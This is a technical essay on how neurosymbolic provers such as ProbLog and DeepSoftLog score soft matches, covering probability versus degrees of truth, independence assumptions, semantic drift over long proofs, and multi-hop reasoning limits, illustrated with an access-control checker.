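A degree of truth measures how far a statement holds, while a probability measures uncertainty about a statement that is either true or false. If half the staff can open a file, one might call it public to degree 0.5, and further investigation would not change that number. But an administrator who thinks a file has a 0.5 probability of being public will move to 0 or 1 after checking its settings.

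Degrees of truth and probabilities also combine differently. In fuzzy logic, a t-norm calculates the degree of "A and B" from the degrees of A and B alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* uses sunshine at noon tomorrow and rain at midnight to show that two separate probabilities do not determine the probability of both events, because the events may be related. Similarly, when a fair coin is tossed once, heads and tails each have probability 0.5. The probability of "heads and tails" is 0, but the probability of "heads and heads" is 0.5. No t-norm can give both answers, since its inputs are 0.5 and 0.5 each time.

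The same numbers can therefore lead to different conclusions. Suppose "f3 is shared" has the value 0.9 and "if f3 is shared, then f3 is public" has the value 0.8. In Łukasiewicz logic, "f3 is public" then has a value of exactly 0.7. Suppose instead that 0.9 is the probability that f3 is shared, and 0.8 is the probability that f3 is public given that it is shared. The cases where f3 is shared contribute 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the probability that f3 is public. The cases where it is not shared contribute between 0 and 0.10, because the premises don't specify how likely f3 is to be public in those cases. The probability that f3 is public is therefore between 0.72 and 0.82. *Degradation in Probability Logic* discusses a result by Gilio that such intervals widen as the number of premises grows.

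*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network can take two probabilities and produce another number between 0 and 1, but the range alone does not make that number a probability. For access control, probability is the more useful interpretation, because a job either has permission or does not.

### Possible worlds

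ProbLog, a probabilistic extension of Prolog, defines exactly what the probability of a conclusion is. The programmer attaches probabilities to some of the facts, each of which is true or false independently of the others. A choice of true or false for each of these facts is a possible world, and ordinary logic determines what else is true in that world. The probability of a conclusion is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) describes this as selecting clauses from a program at random.

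Maene and De Raedt give a standard example. A landslide has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, and either one sets off an alarm. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5 and John with probability 0.4, and anyone who hears it calls. Each of these four uncertain facts can be true or false, so there are 16 possible worlds. The world with a landslide, no earthquake, and only Mary hearing the alarm has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.024.

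The conclusion that Mary calls has two proofs. The proof from the landslide scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the proof from the earthquake scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Their sum, 0.15, is too high because it counts twice the worlds where both events happen and Mary hears the alarm. Those worlds have a total probability of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the exact answer is 0.14. Treating the proofs as independent gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145, which is also too high because both proofs need Mary to hear the alarm. ProbLog avoids these errors by joining all the proofs into one formula and rewriting it so that the arithmetic counts no world twice.

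The Neural Theorem Prover's minimum and maximum would give 0.20, which overstates the probability. Multiplying within each proof and keeping only the best proof gives 0.10, which understates it. (Maene and De Raedt print 0.08 for this second result, but that is the figure for John.)

The number of worlds doubles with every uncertain fact, so exact calculation is often infeasible, and many systems keep only the few best proofs. This leaves out some worlds in which the conclusion is true, so the estimated probability is too low. For an access checker, that usually means a needless refusal. But if a rule permits a job unless its file is in quarantine, underestimating the probability of quarantine makes the checker too likely to permit the job.

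### Soft matches as uncertain facts

DeepSoftLog extends ProbLog by treating each soft match as an uncertain fact of this kind, with the match's similarity score as its probability. The programmer decides which symbols may match softly, so a checker could require exact matches for the names of jobs and files.

In the access checker, the records and the rule are certain and the two matches are not. If these are the only soft matches available, there are four worlds:

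| `opens` matches `reads` | `shared` matches `public` | Probability | Does `permitted(job7)` follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 | yes |
| yes | no | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 | no |
| no | yes | 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 | no |
| no | no | 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 | no |

The answer is again 0.76, but it now has a definite meaning as the total probability of the worlds in which the proof succeeds.

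Even here it is easy to count evidence twice, as Maene and De Raedt do in their own example. They delete the landslide fact from the alarm program and let "landslide" match "earthquake" with a score of 0.5. The landslide proof now needs the earthquake, the match and Mary's hearing, so it still scores 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The exact probability of a call from Mary falls from 0.14 to 0.10, because the earthquake proof works in every world where the landslide proof does. Maene and De Raedt conclude that the probability is unchanged, which counts the earthquake twice. A checker would make the same mistake if it treated two proofs as separate evidence when both relied on the same log entry.

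Maene and De Raedt also ask which similarity functions suit this framework. They want matching two symbols through a third never to score higher than matching them directly, so the score of a and c must be at least the score of a and b times the score of b and c. They prove that a symmetric similarity that gives every symbol a score of 1 with itself meets this condition exactly when it has the Neural Theorem Prover's form, exp(−distance). The proof defines the distance as −ln(similarity), which turns products of scores into sums of distances. The condition then becomes the triangle inequality, under which going through a third symbol is never shorter than going directly.

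If white and grey have a similarity of 0.5, and so do grey and black, then white and black can score as low as 0.25 under product transitivity. Transitivity under the minimum would require at least 0.5. NLProlog's rescaled cosine fails even the product condition. Two vectors that point in opposite directions score 0 with each other, but each can be at right angles to a third vector and score 0.5 with it, in which case the condition requires them to score at least 0.25 with each other.

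The theorem concerns whether scores are consistent with each other, not how often matches are right, so it does not make exp(−distance) the probability that a match is correct. Doubling every distance gives another valid distance and squares every score, so a match that scored 0.80 now scores 0.64. The theorem applies equally to both scores, but at most one can be the probability that `shared` matches `public`. DeepSoftLog includes a factor that scales distances in this way, and Maene and De Raedt suggest choosing it according to the lowest score one wants to allow.

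### What the Countries results measure

The experimental evidence for DeepSoftLog is good, but it concerns learning. On Countries, a dataset of countries' locations and neighbours, the prover has to recover missing facts. For example, it should infer that France is in Europe from the fact that it borders Belgium, which is in Europe. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when true facts score above false ones. Maene and De Raedt gave DeepSoftLog the same rule templates, vector sizes and training objective as the Neural Theorem Prover, and averaged the results over ten runs.

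| System | Task S1 | Task S2 | Task S3 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Theorem Prover | 90.93 | 87.40 | 56.68 |
| DeepSoftLog | 100.0 | 97.67 | 97.90 |

Other systems came closer. The best of them scored 92.36 on S2 and 95.10 on S3.

Maene and De Raedt then replaced DeepSoftLog's probabilistic calculation with the minimum rule, and its score on S2 fell from 97.67 to 23.73. They attributed the drop to the narrow learning signal under the minimum, which kept training from converging properly. The Neural Theorem Prover also uses the minimum and still scored 87.40, so the drop shows that the minimum suits DeepSoftLog's training badly and can't be generalized to other provers that use it.

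These figures, like the Neural Theorem Prover's ranking tests, depend only on the order of the scores, so an administrator cannot use them to tell how often conclusions scored 0.76 are true.

### How likely is it that every match is correct?

Suppose each similarity score were the probability that the match is correct. How likely is it that all the matches in a proof are correct? In 100 requests like job7's, the match of `opens` with `reads` would be wrong in 5, and the match of `shared` with `public` would be wrong in 20.

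If the 5 requests where one match is wrong are all among the 20 where the other is wrong, both matches are correct in 80 of the 100 requests. If the two groups do not overlap, 25 requests have an error and both matches are correct in 75. If the errors are unrelated, we would expect a fifth of the 5, or one request, to be among the 20, so 24 requests would have an error and both matches would be correct in 76.

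The minimum t-norm gives 0.80, the Łukasiewicz t-norm 0.75 and the product t-norm 0.76. If these values are read as probabilities, each rule makes a different assumption about whether errors occur together.

The reasoning extends to any number of matches. Let the probabilities be p₁ to pₙ. Match i is wrong with probability 1 − pᵢ. The probability that at least one match is wrong cannot exceed the sum of these, a fact usually called the union bound. And all the matches together cannot be correct more often than the least reliable of them. So

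max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all correct) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

The product p₁ × … × pₙ lies between the two limits, and independence guarantees that it is the right answer. For a proof with ten soft matches, the limits can be far apart:

| Probability of each match | Errors never coincide | Independent errors | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

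The minimum is therefore an upper bound on the probability that every match is correct. The Neural Theorem Prover would give the proof in the top row a score of 0.95, but if errors tend not to occur together, the probability that all ten matches are correct can be as low as 0.50. That is also below the product, 0.60, so the product is not a lower bound.

If all the matches, records and rules are correct, the conclusion is true. But it may also be true when a match is wrong, because job7 might have permission for some other reason. The lower limit therefore also applies to the conclusion, but the upper limit does not. A checker can use 0.75 as a cautious figure for `permitted(job7)` without knowing how the errors are related.

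### Adams's theorem

The lower limit is a special case of a theorem in probability logic, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* explains, studies how uncertainty flows from the premises of an argument to its conclusion. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, define the uncertainty of a statement as the probability that it is false. The theorem is:

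The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

This applies directly to the exact proof obtained by writing out the matching assumptions. The three given premises each have an uncertainty of 0. The two assumptions, taken for job7 and f3, have uncertainties of 0.05 and 0.20. The conclusion's uncertainty is at most the sum, 0.25, so its probability is at least 0.75.

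Adams and Levine show that this bound cannot be improved using the premises' uncertainties alone. If an argument needs every premise, the errors can always fall so that the conclusion's uncertainty equals their sum, or 1 if the sum is larger. For example, in a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each statement "this ticket loses" has a probability of 0.999, but together the statements imply that no ticket wins, which is certainly false.

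Real arguments often do better because they contain spare evidence. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 say they are Democrats. A single wrong answer could falsify the conclusion that exactly 629 are Democrats, but the conclusion that at least 600 are would survive up to 29 wrong answers. The proof for job7 has no spare evidence, so it fails if either match is wrong. A second proof from separate records would make its conclusion more robust.

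Adams and Levine also treat independence as an inductive assumption, one that needs support from experience. They call an argument "deceptively deductive" if it is valid but its conclusion is probable only because errors in its premises are independent. A long soft proof with a high product score may well be such an argument. Stating the matching assumptions as premises makes the proof valid, but its score still depends on a claim about how errors are distributed that is not among its premises.

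### What event has a probability of 0.8?

All this assumed that 0.80 is a probability, which could mean at least two things. It might be the probability that `shared` and `public` are synonyms in this company's records, or the share of shared files that are public.

The difference matters when a proof uses the match twice. Suppose a job has to merge f3 and f4, which are both shared, and the rule requires both to be public. If 0.80 is the probability that the words are synonyms, both matches are correct with probability 0.80, because they depend on the same event. If instead 80% of shared files are public, whether each file is public is a separate event. The probability that both are public is then 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 if the files are independent, and between 0.60 and 0.80 if they are not.

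ProbLog can express either reading. The first program below has one uncertain fact about the words, and the second has an uncertain fact about each file:

`0.8 :: synonyms.`
`public(F) :- shared(F), synonyms.`

`0.8 :: open_to_all(F).`
`public(F) :- shared(F), open_to_all(F).`

The difference comes from the variable F. *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) explains that each instance of an uncertain fact has its own probability and that all the instances are independent. DeepSoftLog attaches its score to a pair of symbols, so it treats the match as one event and gives the merging job 0.80. If the score describes a proportion of files, 0.80 is too high unless f3 and f4 are public in exactly the same cases.

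The two readings also require different updates when the administrator finds that f3 is shared but not public. If 0.80 was the probability that "shared" and "public" are synonyms, it should fall to 0 for every file, because f3 shows that they are not. If 0.80 was the proportion of shared files that are public, one exception is unsurprising and should hardly change it. At a score of 0.80, the synonym reading gives an 80% chance that every match is correct over 1,000 requests for different shared files, while the proportion reading gives about 200 expected false matches.

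The training doesn't settle which reading is right. The best argument for treating the scores as probabilities is that DeepSoftLog is trained to reduce a cross-entropy loss. If 80% of a group of similar goals are true, giving each of them a score of 0.8 minimizes the average loss, so training pushes scores towards frequencies. But these are the scores of whole goals, not of individual matches, and the frequencies are those of the training examples. If the designers generate the false examples themselves, as they do for the Neural Theorem Prover, they also choose how common false goals are. Only a test on an access checker's requests could show whether a score of 0.8 is calibrated for them.

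### Are errors independent?

The product rule requires independence, and researchers disagree about how much harm this assumption does in systems that combine neural networks with logic. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) lists several popular systems that rely on the assumption, including DeepProbLog, the version of ProbLog in which neural networks supply the probabilities. The paper's example is a network that processes images of a traffic light, with a rule that red and green are never on together.

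An independent network outputs one probability for red and another for green. The probability that both are on, which breaks the rule, is their product. The network therefore satisfies the rule completely only if one of the two probabilities is 0, which means it must be certain that a particular light is off, even with no evidence for that. It cannot represent the belief that exactly one light is on, with red and green equally likely. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that, in general, training pushes independent networks towards this kind of overconfidence.

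Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, blame the bias on the 2024 paper's training setup, which used only examples that obey the rule. They represented each light by a handwritten digit, 1 for on and 0 for off, and told the network only whether a pair obeyed the rule. When the training examples included violations, independent networks learned to read the individual digits almost perfectly. Without violations, the bias came back, and the networks reported both lights as off even when both were on.

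They also point out that independent facts do not force conclusions to be independent, because rules can connect them. The access checker shows how. Suppose both matches are more reliable when a team uses the company's usual vocabulary:

`0.80 :: usual_vocabulary.`
`0.75 :: same_anyway.`
`shared_means_public :- usual_vocabulary.`
`opens_means_reads :- usual_vocabulary.`
`opens_means_reads :- same_anyway.`

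The match of `shared` with `public` still has a probability of 0.80. The match of `opens` with `reads` fails only if both uncertain facts are false, so its probability is also unchanged, at 1 − 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.95. But whenever the first match is correct, so is the second. The probability that both are correct is therefore 0.80, whereas multiplying the two probabilities would give 0.76.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) reply in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* that the traffic-light task is too easy. A pair breaks the rule only if both digits are 1, so the network can infer both digits from any violation. They chose a harder task, in which the network is trained only on whether two digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 then gives perfect answers for the wrong reason, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

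All 20 of their independent networks learned to answer correctly, but 11 had the digits swapped. On average, the networks gave the right answer 99.83% of the time but identified the digits correctly only 45.01% of the time. They were also highly confident, so their average calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 54.96 percentage points. For two different digits, a well-calibrated network would give each of the two possible orders a probability of 0.5. An independent network cannot do this, because giving both possible values of each digit a probability of 0.5 spreads the probability equally over all four combinations, and half of it goes to pairs of identical digits.

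According to the reply, languages like DeepProbLog can represent any such dependence if someone adds the right facts and rules to the program, but in practice people rarely do. That seems a reasonable conclusion, and Marra and colleagues reach much the same view in their 2026 workshop paper. They treat independence as a modelling choice, and the negative results as relevant wherever someone has assumed it. *DeepGraphLog for Layered Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) describes one alternative, in which a neural network can learn dependencies between facts without a rule for each.

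DeepSoftLog, as Maene and De Raedt define it, treats each soft match as an independent fact. An administrator who knows that two teams use words differently could add a rule like the one above. But no one could tell from the vectors for `shared` and `opens` that both matches tend to fail for the same team.

### DeepProofLog's scores

A system may also calculate probabilities of something other than truth. In *DeepProofLog*, Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid the computation needed to reason over possible worlds. Their prover uses exact unification and has a neural network choose among the available steps. At each point, the network assigns the possible next steps probabilities that add up to 1. A derivation's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, and a goal's score is the sum of the probabilities of its successful derivations.

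This score is the chance that a prover choosing its steps at random in this way will reach a proof. Jiao and colleagues say that it describes the prover's behaviour, not uncertainty about the world. Suppose the checker's records contained `reads(job7,f3)` and `public(f3)`, so that only one step was possible at each point. Each step would have a probability of 1, so the goal would score 1 even if the record about f3 was quite likely to be wrong. Jiao and colleagues add an option to give up at any step, so the network can learn to lower such scores, but it can also give a low score to a goal that follows from the records by a valid proof.

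Training does not turn these scores into probabilities of truth either. Jiao and colleagues use a loss that rewards high scores for true goals and low scores for false ones, in proportion to the score. If 80% of a group of identical-looking goals are true, the average loss is lowest when each goal gets a score of 1 rather than 0.8.

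## What happens as a proof uses more soft matches?

The proof for job7 contains two soft matches, one for each condition in the rule. A proof with more of them can go wrong in two ways. If the matches concern different premises, each adds another chance of error, and the probability that all of them are correct lies within the bounds given earlier. Matches can also form a chain, in which each one replaces a concept with a near neighbour. After enough replacements, the last word no longer means what the first one did, a problem known as semantic drift.

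### How a concept drifts

Drift needs something to carry the replacement word on to the next match, and rules can do this. Suppose file labels pass from a disk to an archive and then to a catalogue, and the policy contains two rules:

`catalogue(F,open) :- archive(F,open).`

`archive(F,released) :- disk(F,released).`

The only record is `disk(f3,shared)`, and the goal is `catalogue(f3,public)`. The prover matches `public` with `open` and applies the first rule. It then matches `open` with `released`, applies the second rule, and matches `released` with `shared`. Both rules are true because they only copy a label from one system to the next, and each match looks plausible. But the prover again concludes that a file shared with one team is public.

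Suppose each of these matches scores 0.92, while `public` and `shared` still score 0.80 when matched directly. Multiplying the scores gives the detour 0.92³ ≈ 0.78, slightly less than the direct match, while taking the minimum gives it 0.92. With the minimum rule and a threshold of 0.9, the checker would reject treating `shared` as `public` in one step but accept it in three. The Neural Theorem Prover uses the minimum, so it fails Maene and De Raedt's requirement that a detour never score higher than a direct match.

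Each label either applies to a given file or doesn't, so if f3 is shared but not public, at least one link in the chain must be a false match for f3. The false link can differ from file to file, so an administrator who tests the links separately may find each of them nearly always right.

Suppose there are ten links, and each label covers every file the previous one covered, plus 5 more from a set of 100 shared files. Each matching assumption then holds for 95 of the 100 files. Each file can be added only once, so the exceptions never overlap, and only 50 of the 100 files are public. This is the worst case that the bounds allow. When the matches are for different premises, such as `reads` with `opens` and `public` with `shared`, the exceptions can overlap.

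### What the links guarantee about the ends

If similarity is product-transitive, a chain of five links, each with a similarity of 0.95, guarantees that the first and last words have a similarity of at least 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77. With ten links, the guarantee falls to 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. The actual similarity may be higher, because later vectors in the chain can move back towards the first.

With min-transitive similarity the guarantee stays at 0.95 however long the chain is. This looks like a cure for drift, but it rules out gradual change altogether. Grey ought to be more similar to white than black is, and more similar to black than white is. Maene and De Raedt prove that no min-transitive similarity can allow this. The argument is short:

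1. Suppose white–grey and grey–black both score higher than white–black.
2. Then the lower of those two scores is also higher than white–black.
3. But min-transitivity requires white–black to score at least as high as the lower of the two, which is a contradiction.

The proof doesn't rely on any property of colours, so under min-transitivity no symbol of any kind can lie between two others. Product-transitivity does allow this, as in the earlier example with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25.

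Min-transitivity sorts symbols into groups at any chosen level. Symbols in the same group score at least that level with each other and below it with everything outside. If a chain of ten links, each scoring 0.95, connects `public` with `shared`, the two belong to the same group at 0.95. Someone who knows that they differ has to lower one of the links, and so decide where public files end. Learned vectors don't require that decision. Their scores could be made min-transitive by raising each one to the weakest link of the best chain between the two symbols, but this would build the drift into the scores, for example by raising the score between white and black from 0.25 to 0.5.

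### A calculus that adds up distances

Mardare, Panangaden and Plotkin (2016), in *Quantitative Algebraic Reasoning*, developed a way to keep account of such errors. Ordinary equational reasoning replaces equals with equals. Their version uses statements of the form s =ε t, which mean that s and t are within a distance ε of each other. Two of its rules matter most here:

- If s is within ε of t, and t is within δ of u, then s is within ε + δ of u.
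- If each argument of an operation changes by at most ε, the result changes by at most ε.

The remaining rules are mostly routine. For example, every expression is at distance 0 from itself, distance is symmetric, and any bound implies every looser one. *Quantitative Equational Logic* (Bacci, Mardare and colleagues, 2026) gives the theory in its current form and proves it complete, meaning that every bound that holds in all models of a set of axioms has a proof.

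Similarity scores fit into this calculus if, as before, the distance is −ln(similarity). A score of 0.92 becomes a distance of 0.083. The distances along the detour through the archive add up to 0.25, which converts back to a similarity of 0.78, the same result as multiplying the scores.

The two rules also combine errors differently. The errors from successive replacements of one word add up. But if one argument of a two-argument operation changes by 0.05 and the other by 0.22, the result changes by at most 0.22. The calculus therefore multiplies similarities along a chain of replacements and takes the minimum similarity across the arguments of one expression.

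The second rule assumes that no operation moves two inputs further apart, and access control breaks this assumption. The checker's decision can be treated as an operation that turns a label into "grant" or "refuse", with these two results at distance 1. Labels that should lead to different decisions must then be at least 1 apart, which is a similarity of at most 0.37. `public` and `shared` should lead to different decisions but are only 0.22 apart. The learned distances therefore do not form a model of the theory, and the theory's bounds do not apply to the decision.

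Bacci and colleagues also allow axioms under which an operation reduces distance, for example by halving it. Errors then need not grow with the length of the proof. If every step halved the error it inherited and added 0.05, the total would never exceed 0.1. Soft matching has no step that reduces earlier errors, though an exact check of an intermediate conclusion could serve as one.

*Graded Quantitative Narrowing* (Ayala-Rincón, de Lima and colleagues, 2025) brings the calculus closer to proof search. Each of its rewriting rules has a degree, and its method uses unification to work on expressions that still contain variables.

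### Why multiplied scores favour short proofs

Suppose the checker multiplies its match scores and accepts any proof that scores at least 0.5. Two matches at 0.75 give 0.56 and pass. Ten matches at 0.93 give 0.48 and fail, though each of them is much better than either match in the short proof. The score that every match needs rises quickly with their number:

| Soft matches in the proof | Score each match needs for a total of 0.5 |
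|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.707 |
| 5 | 0.871 |
| 10 | 0.933 |
| 20 | 0.966 |

Rejecting the long proof is correct if the scores are probabilities and the errors are independent. But if the errors always occur together, the proof has no false matches 93% of the time, and the checker still rejects it.

Small errors in the match scores also compound as a proof uses more matches. One match at 0.60 and ten matches at 0.95 both give a proof score of about 0.60. If every score is 5 percentage points too high, the single match is correct 55% of the time, while all ten are correct only 0.90¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. If every score is 4 points too low, the single match is correct 64% of the time and all ten are correct 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time. The same threshold can therefore give different error rates for short and long proofs, and one can't tell whether it is too lenient or too strict for long proofs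 without knowing how the scores are wrong.

The preference for short proofs also affects which proof the system reports. Suppose the records include `permitted(job6)`, and `job6` and `job7` have a similarity of 0.60. Matching the goal directly with this record takes one soft match and scores 0.60. A proper proof through the rules might take four matches at 0.85 and score 0.52, so the system would report that job7 may read the file because it resembles job6. The minimum rule would choose the proof through the rules here, but it would also give a hundred matches at 0.85 the same score as one.

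### Reasoning over a noisy graph

Khashabi, Sadeqi Azer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Possibilities and Limitations of Multi-hop Reasoning Under Linguistic Imperfections*, give the most detailed theory of how such errors limit long chains. They assume two graphs. The meaning graph has one node for each concept and a link wherever two concepts are related. It contains no errors, but the reasoner never sees it. The reasoner sees a language graph, whose nodes are words, and a test of whether two words have the same meaning. Both contain random errors:

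| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of concepts |
| λ | number of words for each concept |
| p₊ | chance that two words keep the link between their concepts |
| p₋ | chance that two words have a link when their concepts have none |
| ε₊ | chance that the test misses two words with the same meaning |
| ε₋ | chance that the test accepts two words with different meanings |

The similarity test resembles a soft match with a threshold, and ε₋ is its rate of false matches. The reasoner treats two words as directly connected if the graph links them or the test accepts them. For two words with unrelated meanings, the chance of being treated as connected is q = p₋ + ε₋ − p₋ε₋, which I call the false-link rate.

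The task is to decide whether the concepts behind two words are joined by a path of d links or by no path at all. The simplest method is to search for a short enough path in the language graph. Khashabi and colleagues measure success by the gap γ, which is the rate at which the method answers "connected" for connected pairs minus the rate for disconnected pairs, so a coin toss has a gap of 0.

**Theorem 1** gives conditions under which the simple search works. Let B(d) be the largest number of concepts within d links of any one concept. If q × B(d)² is below 1/(2eλ²n), the gap is at least

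[1 − (1 − p₊)^(λ²)]^d × [1 − 2e³ε₊^(λ/2)]^(d+1) − 2en(λB(d))²p₋

provided this is positive. (The formula is for ε₋ = 0, since false matches have the same effect as false links and one can count them in the link rates.) The first factor is the chance that every link on the path survives between at least one pair of words. The second is a lower bound on the chance that the words for each concept on the path stay connected with each other. The last term limits the chance of a false path. The first two factors shrink with every hop, just as multiplied match scores do.

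The condition is very strict. With 2,855 concepts of three words each and a B(d) of only 10, q must be below about 7 in 100 million. The language graph has nearly 37 million pairs of words, so this allows fewer than three false links. The formula also gives a guarantee only if the similarity test misses fewer than about 8.5% of synonym pairs.

**Theorem 2** covers the same search when q is at least c/(λn), for some c above 1, and d is at least proportional to log n. There are λn words, so each now has more than one false neighbour on average. Those neighbours have false neighbours too, so the number of words within reach grows exponentially. By the theorem, the search will almost surely find every pair connected, which leaves a gap of 0.

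This claim is too strong at the lowest noise levels it covers. A purely random graph with an average of two links per node leaves about a fifth of its nodes outside its largest connected part. True links and synonyms would connect some of these nodes, but the proof does not use them. Connecting every node takes about log n times as much noise. Even so, most pairs soon look connected whether or not they are, so the mechanism is still real.

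**Theorem 3** assumes this extra noise, with q above c log n/(λn) and d above log n, and concludes that no algorithm can solve the task. The proof takes a meaning graph in which two concepts are connected and removes just enough links to separate them. It then compares the two resulting language graphs as matrices and shows that, relative to their size, the difference shrinks towards zero as n grows. A function of limited precision will therefore usually give the same answer for both. The proof supports a narrower claim than "no algorithm", because an algorithm that inspects individual links can respond to a single missing one.

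### The film experiment

Khashabi and colleagues illustrated the theory with the film section of FB15k-237, a collection of facts from the database Freebase. They used its 2,855 entities and 4,682 links as the meaning graph. From this they generated language graphs with three words per entity and varying rates of false links. They compared the average distance between words whose entities were close, far apart or disconnected in the meaning graph.

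With few false links, disconnected pairs were easy to tell from close pairs but harder to tell from distant ones. As false links increased, almost every pair of words had a very short path between them, so distance no longer helped to show which pairs were truly connected. The change came at a false-link rate of about 1/(λn), or roughly 0.0001. The noise was artificial, and the experiment measured distances, not the accuracy of a working system. The stated value of ε₊ was also 0.7, while the formal definitions assume a value below 0.5.

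Even a false-link rate of 0.0001 gives each word nearly one false neighbour, on average, when there are 8,565 words. A similarity test therefore needs a lower error rate when it has more symbols to tell apart.

A method better than path search could tolerate more noise. At the same rate, about 3,700 pairs of unrelated entities would have at least one false link between their words, but only one or two pairs would have two or more. A reasoner given the sets of synonyms could require two links and discard nearly all the false connections. If each pair of words kept a true link with probability 0.7, requiring two links would lose fewer than one true connection in 2,000.

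### Do the theorems apply to rule-based proofs?

In these graphs, any path counts as an answer. A rule-based prover is more selective, because a false match can contribute to a proof only if it satisfies the next condition of a rule. The theorems also apply only at distances of around log n, which is about 8 for the film data, and they don't specify the exact constants, so they imply nothing definite about a proof with two soft matches.

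But some rules do ask about connectivity. Access policies often put groups inside other groups:

`member(J,G) :- member(J,H), part_of(H,G).`

The prover decides whether job7 belongs to a group by looking for a path of memberships. If group names can match softly, the path may connect a job to the finance group through a series of groups with similar names, and the mechanism behind Theorem 2 applies directly.

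The number of false matches grows with the size of the vocabulary. If a checker has 40 predicates and a false-match rate of 1%, each predicate has about 0.4 false matches on average. If the checker also matches 10,000 group names softly at that rate, each name has about 100. Requiring exact matches for names would therefore remove most of the danger, even if predicates still matched softly.

Multiplying scores also limits the length of a path. If each match scores 0.95 and the threshold is 0.5, a proof can use at most 13 matches. This stops long false paths, but also long true ones. Using the minimum score instead of the product sets no such limit.

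Khashabi and colleagues expect similar results for other tasks that depend on connectivity. They recommend richer representations that need fewer hops, and this advice seems right for provers too.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Khashabi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which combining more than two or three facts made question answering worse. Recent tests of language models have had different results, but they use exact premises and no soft matches, so they measure only whether a model can follow many steps.

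Analyses usually start by assuming that every step has the same accuracy p, so N steps all succeed with probability pᴺ. At 99% accuracy per step, a model would complete 69 steps without error about half the time, and at 99.9% it would complete 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives this relation but finds that real models' step accuracy is not constant and that they may correct their own mistakes.

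In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) fitted the same curve to five older models. The best model at keeping track of variables, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a fitted accuracy of 98.7% per step. A task about alliances and rivalries was much harder, because each new relation implied others and one mistake spread to everything connected with it. The models failed 1,953 of 2,000 attempts. Claude's fitted accuracy was 86.3% per step, which predicts 48% success after five steps, but its actual success rate was 35%.

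Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the 2019 theory in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*. They gave models a random list of equalities and asked whether two variables were equal, which is the connectivity problem without noise. Without step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong 4% of the time for direct equalities and about 85% of the time at three steps. With reasoning, its error rate peaked at about 1% for problems with 144 variables. An earlier reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, was wrong 0.04% of the time at three steps and 0.78% at seven. If its error rate per step had been constant, it would have been wrong only about 0.09% of the time at seven steps.

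These results suggest that the number of steps did not itself cause the barrier of a few hops, since newer models can follow much longer chains when the links are clean. Only the part of the 2019 argument about noise still matters for soft matching.

Longer exact proofs remain difficult for language models when the proofs branch. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested whether eight models could tell if a query was provable from a Prolog program. Half the queries were provable. Most models were close to chance beyond a depth of 10, and the best, GPT-5.5, was right 67% of the time at depth 20. Deeper programs were also longer, so a second test used programs of the same length. Average accuracy for four models still fell, from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10.

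Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, report far better results: most of the 16 open models they tested were nearly perfect on chains of up to 128 steps. But the correct answer in those tests was always "True", so a model could score 100% by always answering "True". When the premises contradicted each other and the expected answer was "Indeterminate", models without reasoning training scored almost zero. The prompt did not tell them to give that answer for contradictions, so the low scores are weak evidence about whether they detected any.

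The direction of the errors matters more for access control. In the Prolog tests, many models increasingly answered "unprovable" as depth grew, which in an access checker would mean needless refusals. Drift leads a soft prover to find proofs that should not exist, which would grant access wrongly. An ordinary Prolog interpreter made neither error on the same programs and took half a second on the largest.

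## Does a high similarity score mean that one predicate can stand in for another?

When the prover used the record `shared(f3)` to satisfy the condition `public(f3)`, it assumed that if f3 is shared, then f3 is public. Two words may appear in the same sentences, belong to the same topic, or apply to mostly the same files without one implying the other. A learned similarity score reflects some mixture of these relationships, and implication is at best one part of it.

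Whether `shared` implies `public` also depends on where people use the words. In a company whose only sharing option is "share with everyone", every shared file is public and the match is always right. In job7's company, an owner can share a file with a single team, so the match is sometimes wrong. A general-purpose encoder gives the pair the same score in both companies, because each word's vector is the same in both.

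### Implication has a direction

Suppose a company has 1,000 shared files, including all 100 of its public files. We can then conclude that any file recorded as public is shared, but the reverse inference is right for only 100 of the 1,000 shared files.

Distance and cosine ignore the order of the two vectors, so each gives both inferences the same score, and no threshold can accept the good inference while rejecting the bad one. A score of 0.80, for example, is too low for the good inference and far too high for the bad one.

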